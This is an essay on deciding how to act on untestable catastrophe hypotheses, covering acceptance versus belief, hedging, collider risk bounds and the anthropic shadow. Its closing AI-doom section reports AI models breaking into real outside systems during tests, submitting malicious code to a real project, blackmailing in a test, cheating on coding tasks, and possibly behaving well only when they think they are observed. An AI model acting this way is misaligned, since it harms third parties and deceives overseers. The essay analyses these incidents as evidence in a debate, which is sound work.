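# Acting on Untestable Catastrophe Hypotheses Without Believing Them

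## What is it to act on a hypothesis without believing it?

A householder who insures against fire usually believes that her house almost certainly won't burn down. She pays the premium because a fire would ruin her and the premium does not. This kind of choice is harder to judge when the hypothesis is about how humanity could end, such as through an accident at a particle collider, a runaway change in the climate, a hostile reply from space, a terrorist with an engineered disease, or an AI system that nobody can switch off. A person may think each of these improbable, and some of them cannot be tested before it is too late to act. Decision theory, game theory and philosophy all bear on whether she, or a whole society, can still sensibly take the actions that would be appropriate if such a hypothesis were true. The answer depends first on what "acting on" a hypothesis means.

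A person's credence in a proposition is how probable she takes it to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If a householder thinks that one in five hundred houses like hers burns in a given year, and knows nothing unusual about her own, her credence in a fire should be about 0.002. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true in response to evidence. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, the philosopher Laura Soter starts from the standard picture, on which beliefs form more or less by themselves as evidence comes in, and nobody can adopt one merely because it would be useful. Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence. Some treat them as separate kinds of mental state, and Soter (2025) leaves the matter open in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*. The disagreement matters little here, because on most views the householder can have a credence of 0.002 in a fire and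 believe that there will not be one.

The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write H for a hypothesis and p for someone's credence in it, and suppose that her act makes no difference to whether H is true. Then:

EV(act) = p × (value of the act if H is true) + (1 − p) × (value of the act if H is false)

A policy is a standing decision about a whole class of occasions. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass 2009), a study of promises in contract law, mentions the food columnist Mark Bittman, who eats no animal products before six in the evening. Bittman has reasons for the policy (his health, the environment, and wanting a moderate rule he will stick to), but he does not go through them again at every breakfast. The policy rules out some options before he weighs any.

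### Four ways to take a fire seriously

Let H be the proposition that the householder's home will burn down within the year. If she believed H, she would expect the fire and be surprised to find the house still standing on New Year's Eve. She could not make herself believe H just by deciding to, and good evidence that the wiring was sound would tend to make her stop believing it.

She can have a contingency plan without anything like that expectation. If the smoke alarm sounds, she will take the children down the back stairs and count heads at the gate. The plan commits her to act if a stated sign appears, and it requires almost nothing of her until then. Klass illustrates this structure with Jones, a café owner who intends to buy the building next door only if she can get a construction loan. Because Jones treats the loan as an open question, she can plan both for getting it and for not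 getting it, and she is under less pressure to start on the costly preliminaries. A contingency plan has the same merit, but it works only if its sign appears in time. If a fire set off no alarm until the roof fell in, the back stairs would be useless.

A hedge is an action taken now because H might be true, even though it involves some loss if H is false. Buying fire insurance and installing a smoke alarm are hedges. So is taking an umbrella with a credence of 0.4 in rain, an example from Schulz's *Partial Reliance*. Nobody in these cases treats the fire or the rain as settled. The credence stays in the calculation as a weight, and if it fell far enough, the hedge would no longer be worthwhile. The arithmetic for how low it can go when the stakes are very high comes later.

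A householder might instead reason throughout as if H were true. She would cancel the new kitchen, put the furniture into storage, look for a flat to rent from the autumn, and not plant the fruit trees. She need not believe in the fire any more than her neighbour does. She has adopted a conditional policy, a standing rule to do what would be right if H were true, and her credence in H plays no part in her deliberation. Unlike the plan for the back stairs, this policy applies even without any sign of fire.

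People who argue about catastrophes often shift from one of these to another. They usually start with insurance, which almost everyone accepts as sensible, and end by recommending that people organise life or government around the disaster. The insurance example supports hedging but not the conditional policy, since the insured householder still orders the kitchen.

### Premises without belief

Most of the literature on whether people can reason from premises they do not believe is about acceptance. To accept a proposition, in the sense used here, is to choose to use it as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the idea its best-known formulation in 1989. Soter quotes him as saying that to accept that p is to follow "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", so that p serves as a premise either everywhere or only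 in certain settings. Acceptance is therefore voluntary in a way that belief is not. The standard illustration is a lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. She accepts that he is innocent while she tries the case, because her professional role requires it, but not when she is at brunch with friends.

Cohen drew two further contrasts between belief and acceptance that bear on catastrophes. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. And a person who accepts some premises also accepts whatever she sees to follow from them, which is not true of belief. Someone who accepts that civilisation will end within ten years therefore accepts, once she sees the implications, that her pension is worthless and that a twenty-year research programme will never be finished. She accepts both conclusions in full, whereas if she had only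 given the hypothesis a low credence, she would have drawn them more weakly.

Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and unreasonable to accept it in another where it is just as relevant. Belief does not vary with context in this way. As Soter points out, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun and to stop on Thursdays. Bratman also distinguished acceptance from pretending and from supposing something for the sake of argument.

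One of his examples concerns a man planning a large construction project, who must decide now whether to do all of it at once or to split it in two. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that every one of them will charge the top of the range, and asks whether he could still afford the whole job. If somebody offered him a bet on the final bill, he would guess lower. His opinion about the costs is the same in both cases, but the budget and the bet call for different premises. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, who quotes the example in order to attack it, counts five sorts of reason that Bratman gives for accepting what one does not believe:

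- it simplifies reasoning;
- one kind of error may cost more than another;
- people who cooperate need common ground;
- loyalty may call for it, as when someone leaves a friend's alleged crime out of account in drawing up a guest list, though he would not do so on a jury;
- some planning cannot start without it. A soldier who doubts that he will live through the day still plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to make it.

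Cohen and Bratman use "acceptance" slightly differently. For Cohen, on Soter's reading, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise, whether or not she also believes it. Bratman treats belief as the default background of deliberation and acceptance as an adjustment to that background, so the interesting cases are those where the two diverge. Soter follows Bratman, whose emphasis is more useful here because the difficulty lies in acting on a catastrophe hypothesis without believing it.

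Bratman's theory also applies to ordinary householders. In Klass's retelling, the café owner Jones knows that buildings sometimes burn. She assumes that the shop next door will still be there when she decides whether to expand into it, but she considers the risk of fire when she thinks about insurance. Most people with a house do the same. They accept that there will be no fire when they order a kitchen, and they still insure against one. Accepting an uncertain proposition is therefore common, but in daily life people nearly always accept that things will go normally. A person who adopts a catastrophe as her standing premise does the opposite. She also applies her premise in every context, whereas Jones's assumption was harmless because she limited it to planning the expansion.

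Some philosophers would object to her reasoning at an earlier point. Muñoz (2017) mentions a familiar requirement on practical reason, which he calls "alleged", that one must believe a proposition to take it for granted in deciding what to do. A stricter requirement, which Schulz discusses, allows a person to rely only on what she knows. Carrying an umbrella on a credence of 0.4 that it will rain counts against the stricter requirement, because it looks perfectly rational even though the person doesn't know that it will rain. But the example does little to challenge the belief requirement, because she doesn't take rain for granted. She relies only on the claim that it may rain, which she believes. Bratman's builder is a better counterexample to the belief requirement, because he takes the top figures for granted without believing them, and most readers find nothing wrong with that.

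### What accepting takes

Definitions like Cohen's leave unclear what happens in the mind of someone who accepts something she disbelieves. Soter tries to explain this. She starts from the claim that a belief, once formed, automatically influences a person's inferences, plans, attention and emotional reactions. To accept something else, the person has to interfere with that influence, and Soter calls this interference gating.

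Roughly, the person first has to notice where the unwanted belief is influencing her. She then blocks its usual effects, stopping herself from drawing an inference, dropping a precaution or making a remark because of it. Finally, she redirects her thinking. She can fall back on what she would have thought if she had never formed the belief, act as if the matter were undecided, or reason from a positive alternative. In Soter's toy case, someone who believes that Joe stole the money might only keep that belief from influencing her, or might go further and proceed as if Amy stole it.

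People can gate low confidence and uncertainty as well as firm belief, so the account covers the householder. She would have to gate her credence of 0.002 and the ease of mind that normally comes with it. Every time she caught herself thinking about next summer in the garden, she would have to stop and think about the flat instead. Soter therefore concludes that acceptance is a long series of small acts of control and cannot be a single decision. It takes effort, some people do it better than others, and they slip when tired or distracted.

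Accepting a hypothesis without believing it is much harder when the hypothesis affects more of what a person does. Someone who accepts for one morning that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch only has to arrive early, make no other arrangements and avoid dwelling on the last three occasions. A father who accepts in general that his daughter is telling the truth, though he believes that she is lying about something serious, has to watch himself in nearly everything they do together. Acceptance is also harder when the hypothesis is further from the evidence. Anyone can suppose that a herd of angry elephants is standing outside the building in order to see what would follow, but Soter thinks it would be implausibly difficult to really accept this and let it govern the day. A catastrophe hypothesis that affects every long-term plan, and in which a person has almost no credence, is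 hard to accept for both reasons.

Soter's evidence that people can do this comes from research on emotion. Psychologists distinguish strategies that prevent an emotion from arising, such as avoiding the situation or thinking about it differently, from strategies that manage its effects once it has arisen. A person who keeps a neutral face while still feeling disgusted is using the second kind. Experiments have found that this kind of suppression draws on the limited mental resources people use to control their behaviour, and that it makes them worse at other demanding tasks done at the same time. Soter proposes that acceptance is the same operation applied to beliefs. In both cases the person leaves the underlying state alone and controls its effects, and can do so for reasons that would be the wrong kind of reason for having the state.

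Soter is arguing by analogy. The experiments she cites measured how people handle disgust, fear or anger, and none asked anyone to plan for weeks from a premise they disbelieved. They also deal mainly with emotion's effects on faces, voices and behaviour. Soter grants that psychologists have done less work on suppressing its effects on reasoning, and that brute suppression may be especially poor at this, yet beliefs have most of their effects through reasoning. In her later paper she predicts that acceptance will have psychological downsides like those of emotional suppression, but says nobody has tested this. The emotion research makes it credible that people can suppress a belief's effects for a while in a limited setting. It gives much less reason to think that they can run their lives on a premise they disbelieve, or that the belief would stay the same if they did.

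Behaving as if the fire were coming isn't enough for the householder. Her conditional policy covers decisions that nobody foresaw when she adopted it, and to make those in the spirit of the policy she has to reason from the premise that the fire is coming. Soter separates a thin version of "acting as if", in which a person changes only her outward conduct, from a thick version, acceptance, which also changes her attention, memory and inference. Soter's own objection to the thin version is that it is brittle, because the person is always one unguarded moment away from acting on what she really thinks. But Soter is writing about friendship, where insincerity is itself a fault. A precaution against fire has no one to be insincere to, and the householder can move her furniture while privately finding the exercise silly.

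### Do credences leave acceptance anything to do?

A Bayesian, in the sense used here, holds that a rational agent has credences in the relevant propositions and chooses the act with the highest expected value. She will question what acceptance adds. The householder's credences and values already determine the expected value of every act open to her, and so which act is best. Reasoning from an accepted premise either leads the householder to that act, in which case the premise was unnecessary, or leads her to one that is worse according to her own credences and values.

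Paglieri makes a version of this argument without the numbers. Bratman's builder believes that costs at the top of the range are unlikely but possible, and that they would put him in serious financial trouble. He wants to avoid that trouble and also to finish the building in reasonable time. Paglieri argues that the builder's caution follows from these beliefs and goals, with no need for a special attitude called acceptance. Similarly, a person who clutches her bag in a rough part of town need not accept that each passer-by is a thief. She believes that a theft is possible and would hate to lose the bag. The loyal host and the impartial juror can share the same belief about the accused friend and differ only in what they are trying to do.

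Paglieri is surely right about the bag. It is a hedge, and calling it acceptance only confuses matters. The builder is a harder case for him, as some invented figures show. Suppose ten subcontractors each quote a range of $8,000 to $12,000, and the builder has $110,000. On his cautious premise the job costs $120,000, so he splits it. Yet if the ten bills were independent and every figure in the range were equally likely, the chance of the total exceeding $110,000 would be only about 1 in 400. Beliefs about what is possible and a wish to avoid trouble do not by themselves settle whether that chance justifies the delay. The builder would have to estimate the chance and the costs of the delay and the overrun. The premise lets him skip these estimates, and it may lead him to the wrong decision.

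It may also protect him from a mistake. The figure of 1 in 400 depends on the bills being independent, and in practice a rise in wages or in the price of timber would push up all ten together. A builder who cannot estimate how strongly the costs move together can still add up the top figures. The standard reply to the Bayesian draws on this kind of consideration. In the opening of the same essay, as reprinted in Bratman (1999), Bratman describes agents who have serious limits on their resources and a basic need to coordinate, both with other people and with themselves over time. Such agents cannot recompute everything at every step. They settle some questions so that they can get on with others, and they use their settled plans to decide which options deserve any thought.

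The case for fixed premises is stronger for groups than for individuals. Suppose the members of a town council have credences of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 in a severe flood within the decade. The council's engineers have no single credence to work from, and if each department planned on its own chief's opinion, the sea wall and the drains would not match. A shared assumption lets the work proceed, and members who think it too pessimistic can still build to it. Groups also mostly avoid the psychological difficulty that Soter describes, because a figure in a planning document stays fixed without anyone having to monitor their own thoughts.

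The Bayesian can account for much of this. Thinking takes time and a mismatched drain causes problems, so she can assess adopting a premise as another act with an expected value. That seems correct, and it limits how much the reply can establish. Limited agents have good reason to use fixed premises, but which premises they should fix, and for how long, still depends on how probable the alternatives are and how much is at stake. If the builder's top figures had been ten times any plausible bill, a shortage of time would not have excused him for using them. Acceptance helps people carry out decisions under constraint, but they still need credences to justify choosing one premise over another.

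The need for a fixed premise is also no reason to choose the catastrophe as that premise. In a discussion of people with imprecise credences, Lennertz (2022) argues that a person can accept, in Bratman and Cohen's sense, that the probability of something has a particular value. The council could therefore accept that the chance of a severe flood is 0.05, and its engineers would share a number to use in hedging. Accepting that the flood will come would also give them a shared premise, but they would build the town differently.

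### Where the hedger and the accepter part company

We can calculate the difference for the householder. Suppose a dry summer has raised her credence in a fire to 0.05, and $40,000 worth of her possessions are uninsured. She can leave everything where it is. She can move the most valuable things to a friend's house in town for $200, which would reduce her loss in a fire to $10,000. Or she can move everything into storage for $3,000 and lose nothing in a fire.

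| | Loss if the fire comes | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss at a credence of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | $40,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Move the valuables | $10,200 | $200 | $700 |
| Empty the house | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If she accepts that the fire will come, she empties the house, because $3,000 is the smallest loss in the first column. If she accepts that it won't, she leaves everything. Moving the valuables is not the best choice on either premise, but it has the lowest expected loss at any credence between about 0.007 and 0.28. At a credence of 0.05, its expected loss is $2,300 lower than that of emptying the house and $1,300 lower than that of leaving everything. Many sensible precautions against larger disasters are also not the best choice on either premise. For example, a government that gave a small credence to a global collapse of harvests might store grain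 and seed, which would seem excessive if it took the collapse to be impossible and inadequate if it took the collapse to be certain.

The two approaches sometimes recommend the same thing. If moving only the valuables were not an option, emptying the house would have the lower expected loss at any credence above 0.075. A hedger with a credence of 0.1 would then empty the house, as would the woman who treats the fire as settled, but they would act differently afterwards. The hedger would keep her order for the new kitchen if the supplier allowed cancellations, and she would start bringing the furniture back after a week of heavy rain. The other woman would already have cancelled the kitchen, and the rain would give her no reason to bring anything back until she decided to give up the premise.

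## What makes a catastrophe hypothesis untestable, and what does that change?

The hedger could bring her furniture home after a week of heavy rain, because rain makes a fire less likely. People who hedge against the end of humanity may never get a week like that. Evidence can fail to reach them before they have to decide for four different reasons:

- The test would itself be the catastrophe. If a particle collider could destroy the Earth, the direct way to find out would be to switch it on.
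- Nobody would be left to record a positive result. Every civilisation that looks back over its history finds that it has survived so far, however dangerous that history was.
- The hypothesis predicts the same observations as its rivals. An AI system that means people well and one that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop would look alike in the meantime. So would an empty galaxy and one full of hostile aliens in hiding.
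- The evidence would come too late. A terrorist with an engineered disease may give no sign until after releasing it, and clear signs of a runaway change in the climate might appear only when no cut in emissions could stop it.

These obstacles often occur together but need different remedies. Better surveillance, for example, might give earlier warning of the disease but would not help with the collider.

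### When waiting teaches nothing

Let p be a person's credence in a hypothesis H before she observes E. Bayes' rule gives the credence she should have afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × p / [P(E | H) × p + P(E | not-H) × (1 − p)]

Here P(E | H) is the probability of observing E if H is true. How much her credence changes depends on the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). If the observation has the same probability k either way, the ratio is 1 and the right-hand side becomes kp / [kp + k(1 − p)]. This simplifies to p, so her credence doesn't change.

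Suppose someone has a credence of 0.05 in some danger, and each quiet year is 90% as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten quiet years should lower their credence to about 0.018, and thirty to about 0.002. If a quiet year is equally likely either way, their credence after thirty of them should still be 0.05.

If a hypothesis can't be tested, we can't justify putting off an expensive precaution by saying that we will know more next year. But experience will also never give someone who takes the precaution a reason to stop. After thirty years, a hedge that costs $200 a year has cost her $6,000, and the case for spending the next $200 is as strong as it was for the first. Someone following a conditional policy is in an even worse position, because her policy never depended on her credence and nothing will happen that might prompt her to reconsider it.

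Untestability does not make a hypothesis improbable, though. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves any credence unchanged, whether it is 0.6 or 0.0001. Because the ratio compares a hypothesis with its rivals, an observation that cannot favor the catastrophe hypothesis over a rival with the same predictions cannot favor the rival either. The credence has to come from elsewhere, such as an account of how the danger would work or a record of similar cases. Arguments of this kind can change without new observations, since a critic can find a mistake in one without running an experiment, as physicists experienced in 1999 and 2000.

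### The collider on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might make black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, the physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible. He added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider would make a lump of matter called a strangelet.

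Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks, while a strangelet would also contain strange quarks. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, set out what a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable, and so would small, negatively charged lumps of it. RHIC's collisions would have to produce such a lump, which would have to survive as it slowed down in the surrounding matter and then fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a strangelet with a positive charge, or one that decayed quickly, would be harmless. Kent accepted that most experts found the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing.

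Nobody could test the hypothesis directly, so physicists looked for similar collisions that had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, the report of a panel that included Wilczek himself, argued that the Moon's survival was powerful evidence of safety. This argument has a gap, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might pass through without reacting, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave one almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode,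 so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be.

Both groups gave upper bounds on the chance that ten years of running RHIC would destroy the Earth. Kent multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Source | Upper bound | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
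| The same version, less cautious assumptions | 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Revised version, less cautious assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The panel's first version described the bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted the elementary point that a bound of 2 in 100,000 allows for about 100,000 expected deaths. Counting the people who would never be born, he puts the figure very roughly at ten trillion. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. In his 2003 paper, Kent asked in reply whether anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to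 kill exactly 120 people. He also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million. Applied to everyone on Earth, the same standard would require the yearly risk of killing them all to be below about 1 in 10^15.

Kent's figure of 100,000 deaths from RHIC was an upper bound, not an estimate. Such a bound is compatible with a true risk of zero, and he thought the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. His calculation shows only that the bounds were not reassuring by themselves, though the physicists had suggested they were. He seems to me clearly right about that. The panel effectively conceded the point when it recalculated its bounds, making them ten times tighter, and withdrew its judgement that they were comfortable. According to Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds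 for strangelet production at RHIC*, the panel also acknowledged that strangelets with particular unlucky properties would invalidate every bound of this kind. Its case for safety then rested on theory. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never went back to the government for authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

RHIC went ahead, and *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) looks back on a quarter-century of discoveries there. That record rules out a large risk of sudden destruction, but it can hardly distinguish a small risk from none. If the risk over ten years had been 2 in 100,000, the chance of getting through them safely would have been 0.99998, compared with 1 if there had been no risk. The likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the machine's success does almost nothing to settle the original disagreement. Dar and colleagues also gave a separate bound, 2 in a million,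 for a slow disaster that could take up to a billion years to consume the planet. Twenty-five uneventful years would be expected on that hypothesis too.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When nobody can test a hypothesis, people rely on arguments about it, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really estimated P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. The reader needs P(X):

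P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The argument from exploding stars took about thirty steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Even careful experts make mistakes with dangerous experiments. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight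 megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

The formula particularly limits how much reassurance very low risk estimates can provide. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine near Geneva. If there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning behind this number is wrong, the number contributes a negligible amount to the total probability of disaster.

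The key quantity is P(X | not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. For the LHC, they calculated that it would have to be below 0.15% if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought it was too bold to assume a figure that small without a substantive argument. A defender of the LHC could reply that a mistake in a safety paper leaves the Earth about as safe as it was before anyone wrote the paper. Black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate, and grow quickly, and a physicist who finds each of these very improbable might reasonably put the chance of disaster well below 0.15%. But she could not just multiply the three probabilities, because one mistake in fundamental physics might make all three events more likely.

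Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. Strangelets, unlike the pencil, have a proposed mechanism for causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper and found that, even with a 90% chance that their method was wrong, a reader should raise the report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

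They advised testing the argument, since nobody could test the catastrophe. Other people can repeat the calculations, and a separate argument can cover the cases where the original one fails. Steven Giddings and Mangano used such backup arguments in their safety analysis of the LHC. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, as a disaster requires, and that if any did, similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Checks like these can lower a reasonable person's credence in an untestable hypothesis without any direct experiment.

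### What survivors can learn from surviving

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another weakness in the cosmic-ray argument in 2005, about five years after RHIC started running. They argued that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safe physical laws, because even in a universe where planets often blew up, all observers would be on planets that hadn't. They tried to correct for this using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues add that this figure depends on a complex model of planet formation and on the reasoning about observers.

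Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the underlying idea into a simple formula. Suppose there was a probability P that a catastrophe would happen during some period of the Earth's past, and a probability Q that there would be observers today if it did. Without the catastrophe, there would certainly be observers. The probability of a catastrophe followed by observers is then PQ, and the probability of no catastrophe, with observers, is 1 − P. Anyone who is around to ask should therefore infer that the catastrophe happened with probability

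PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. Half of all such planets suffer the catastrophe, but only about one in eleven of those with observers went through it. For any P below 1, the inferred probability approaches zero as Q does. This missing part of the record is called the "anthropic shadow". Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people who use Earth's history to estimate how often asteroid impacts or giant volcanic eruptions occur will underestimate the frequency of the deadliest ones.

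Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this biases estimates of risk. The formula is correct, but it concerns whether the catastrophe happened, given a known P. People who use the historical record usually want to estimate P, and their own survival is also evidence about P.

Let P be the probability of a catastrophe and Q the probability that we would survive one. The probability that we survive and find no catastrophe in our record is 1 − P, the same figure that an observer watching safely from another planet would use. It is the product of the probability that we survive, 1 − P + PQ, which is higher when P is lower, and the probability of a clean record given that we survive, (1 − P) / (1 − P + PQ). If we take survival for granted, we use only the second probability. When Q is zero, that equals 1 whatever P is, so we appear to learn nothing about P from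 the record.

Whether someone counts survival as evidence makes a large difference. In this example, Q is again 0.1, and P is 0.5 in a dangerous world and 0.01 in a safe one. If she takes survival for granted, a clean record gives her a likelihood ratio of 0.91, and she hardly changes her mind. If she counts survival as evidence, the ratio is 0.51, and her odds on the dangerous world fall by almost half.

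An observation can be evidence even if nobody could have observed the opposite, as the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, yet he can reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. Thomas's side of the argument looks strong to me for a single planet. It is less secure if the universe contains a vast number of planets, because there would then be survivors somewhere on either hypothesis, and philosophers disagree about how much a person learns from being one of them. In any case, the shadow applies only to events that would have removed the observers. Astronomers can watch distant stars explode, which is one reason the supernova argument was better than pointing to the Earth's own survival.

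### Are forecasts of AI doom unfalsifiable?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that an AI far more capable than humanity would kill everyone if built with methods like today's. They expect training to leave it with goals nobody intended, which it would pursue once it was strong enough. They also argue that no earlier test could settle the matter, because engineers can try their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work on the first attempt with a system that could.

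Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory is credible only if it also makes predictions about earlier systems. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases fit human-like motives better than alien ones. They also criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for discounting the friendly behaviour of most AI systems on the grounds that companies train them to sound friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison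 everyone.

The cookie example proves less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The poisoning hypothesis stays improbable only because offices have seen a great many cookies and very few poisonings. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, so the forecast depends heavily on its theoretical argument, which Barnett and colleagues also attack. Evolution could shape human motives only indirectly, through the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network, so they expect an AI system's motives to follow its training much more closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of their essay pointed out that training makes all those adjustments according to a simple scoring rule. That gives engineers less precise control than you might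 expect from the number of parameters.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that current models could not take over or survive without people, so they have nothing to gain by trying, and that they probably detect when someone is testing them. If so, the absence of plots is no evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. But if both sides expect current models to behave well, that behaviour doesn't support the forecast either.

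Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes the dispute more tractable by asking separately how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its makers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He also doubts there will be a sudden jump from systems weak enough to study to systems too strong to stop. If capabilities grow gradually, lessons from earlier systems should apply to later ones.

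Several incidents in 2026 bear on these parts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

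These incidents count against the view that companies can easily train AI systems to behave as intended. The replay also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a model's friendly statements are weak evidence of what it will do. But the evidence favours their critics on the clean break. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the safe period as one in which an AI system cannot escape onto the internet, yet these models reached outside systems while still far too weak to threaten humanity, and people had time to investigate. The book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet nobody tests it properly or suspects AI of its cyberattacks. Kraus found that implausible, and the 2026 incidents support that judgement, since Anthropic investigated its own models' break-ins and published its findings.

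Newer Claude models attacked less often in the Institute's scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The decline could mean that companies are learning from their mistakes, or that the models behave well only when they think they are being observed. None of the incidents tests whether a far more capable system would want to kill everyone or would succeed. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it did find that models pursued assigned tasks recklessly, which is compatible with both human-like and alien motives.

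### Why bets on extinction do not reveal credences

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't show how seriously people take their own forecasts, because nobody can collect if extinction happens. Even someone who is 90% sure of extinction should refuse to bet on it and could safely bet against it, since they would either win or never have to pay.

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. This is effectively a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Taking it makes sense for Yudkowsky if he thinks extinction is likely enough, but it would also make sense for someone who was certain of surviving and owed money on a credit card at 20%.

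The lender's side is no clearer. In the comments under the essay by Barnett and colleagues, two readers tried to negotiate a similar deal, with repayment at the end of 2034. The prospective lender expected his investments to grow by 7.5% a year, reaching 1.92 times their value after nine years. He guessed that there was a 25% chance that the borrower wouldn't repay him for reasons unrelated to AI, so he needed 1.92 / 0.75, or 2.56 times his money. He put the chance of extinction this century much lower than 1%, but if he had added a 5% chance of it, he would have needed 2.69 times. Raising his estimate of ordinary default from 25% to 30% instead would have brought the figure to 2.74, so the price was more sensitive to his trust in the borrower than to an equal change in his credence in extinction.

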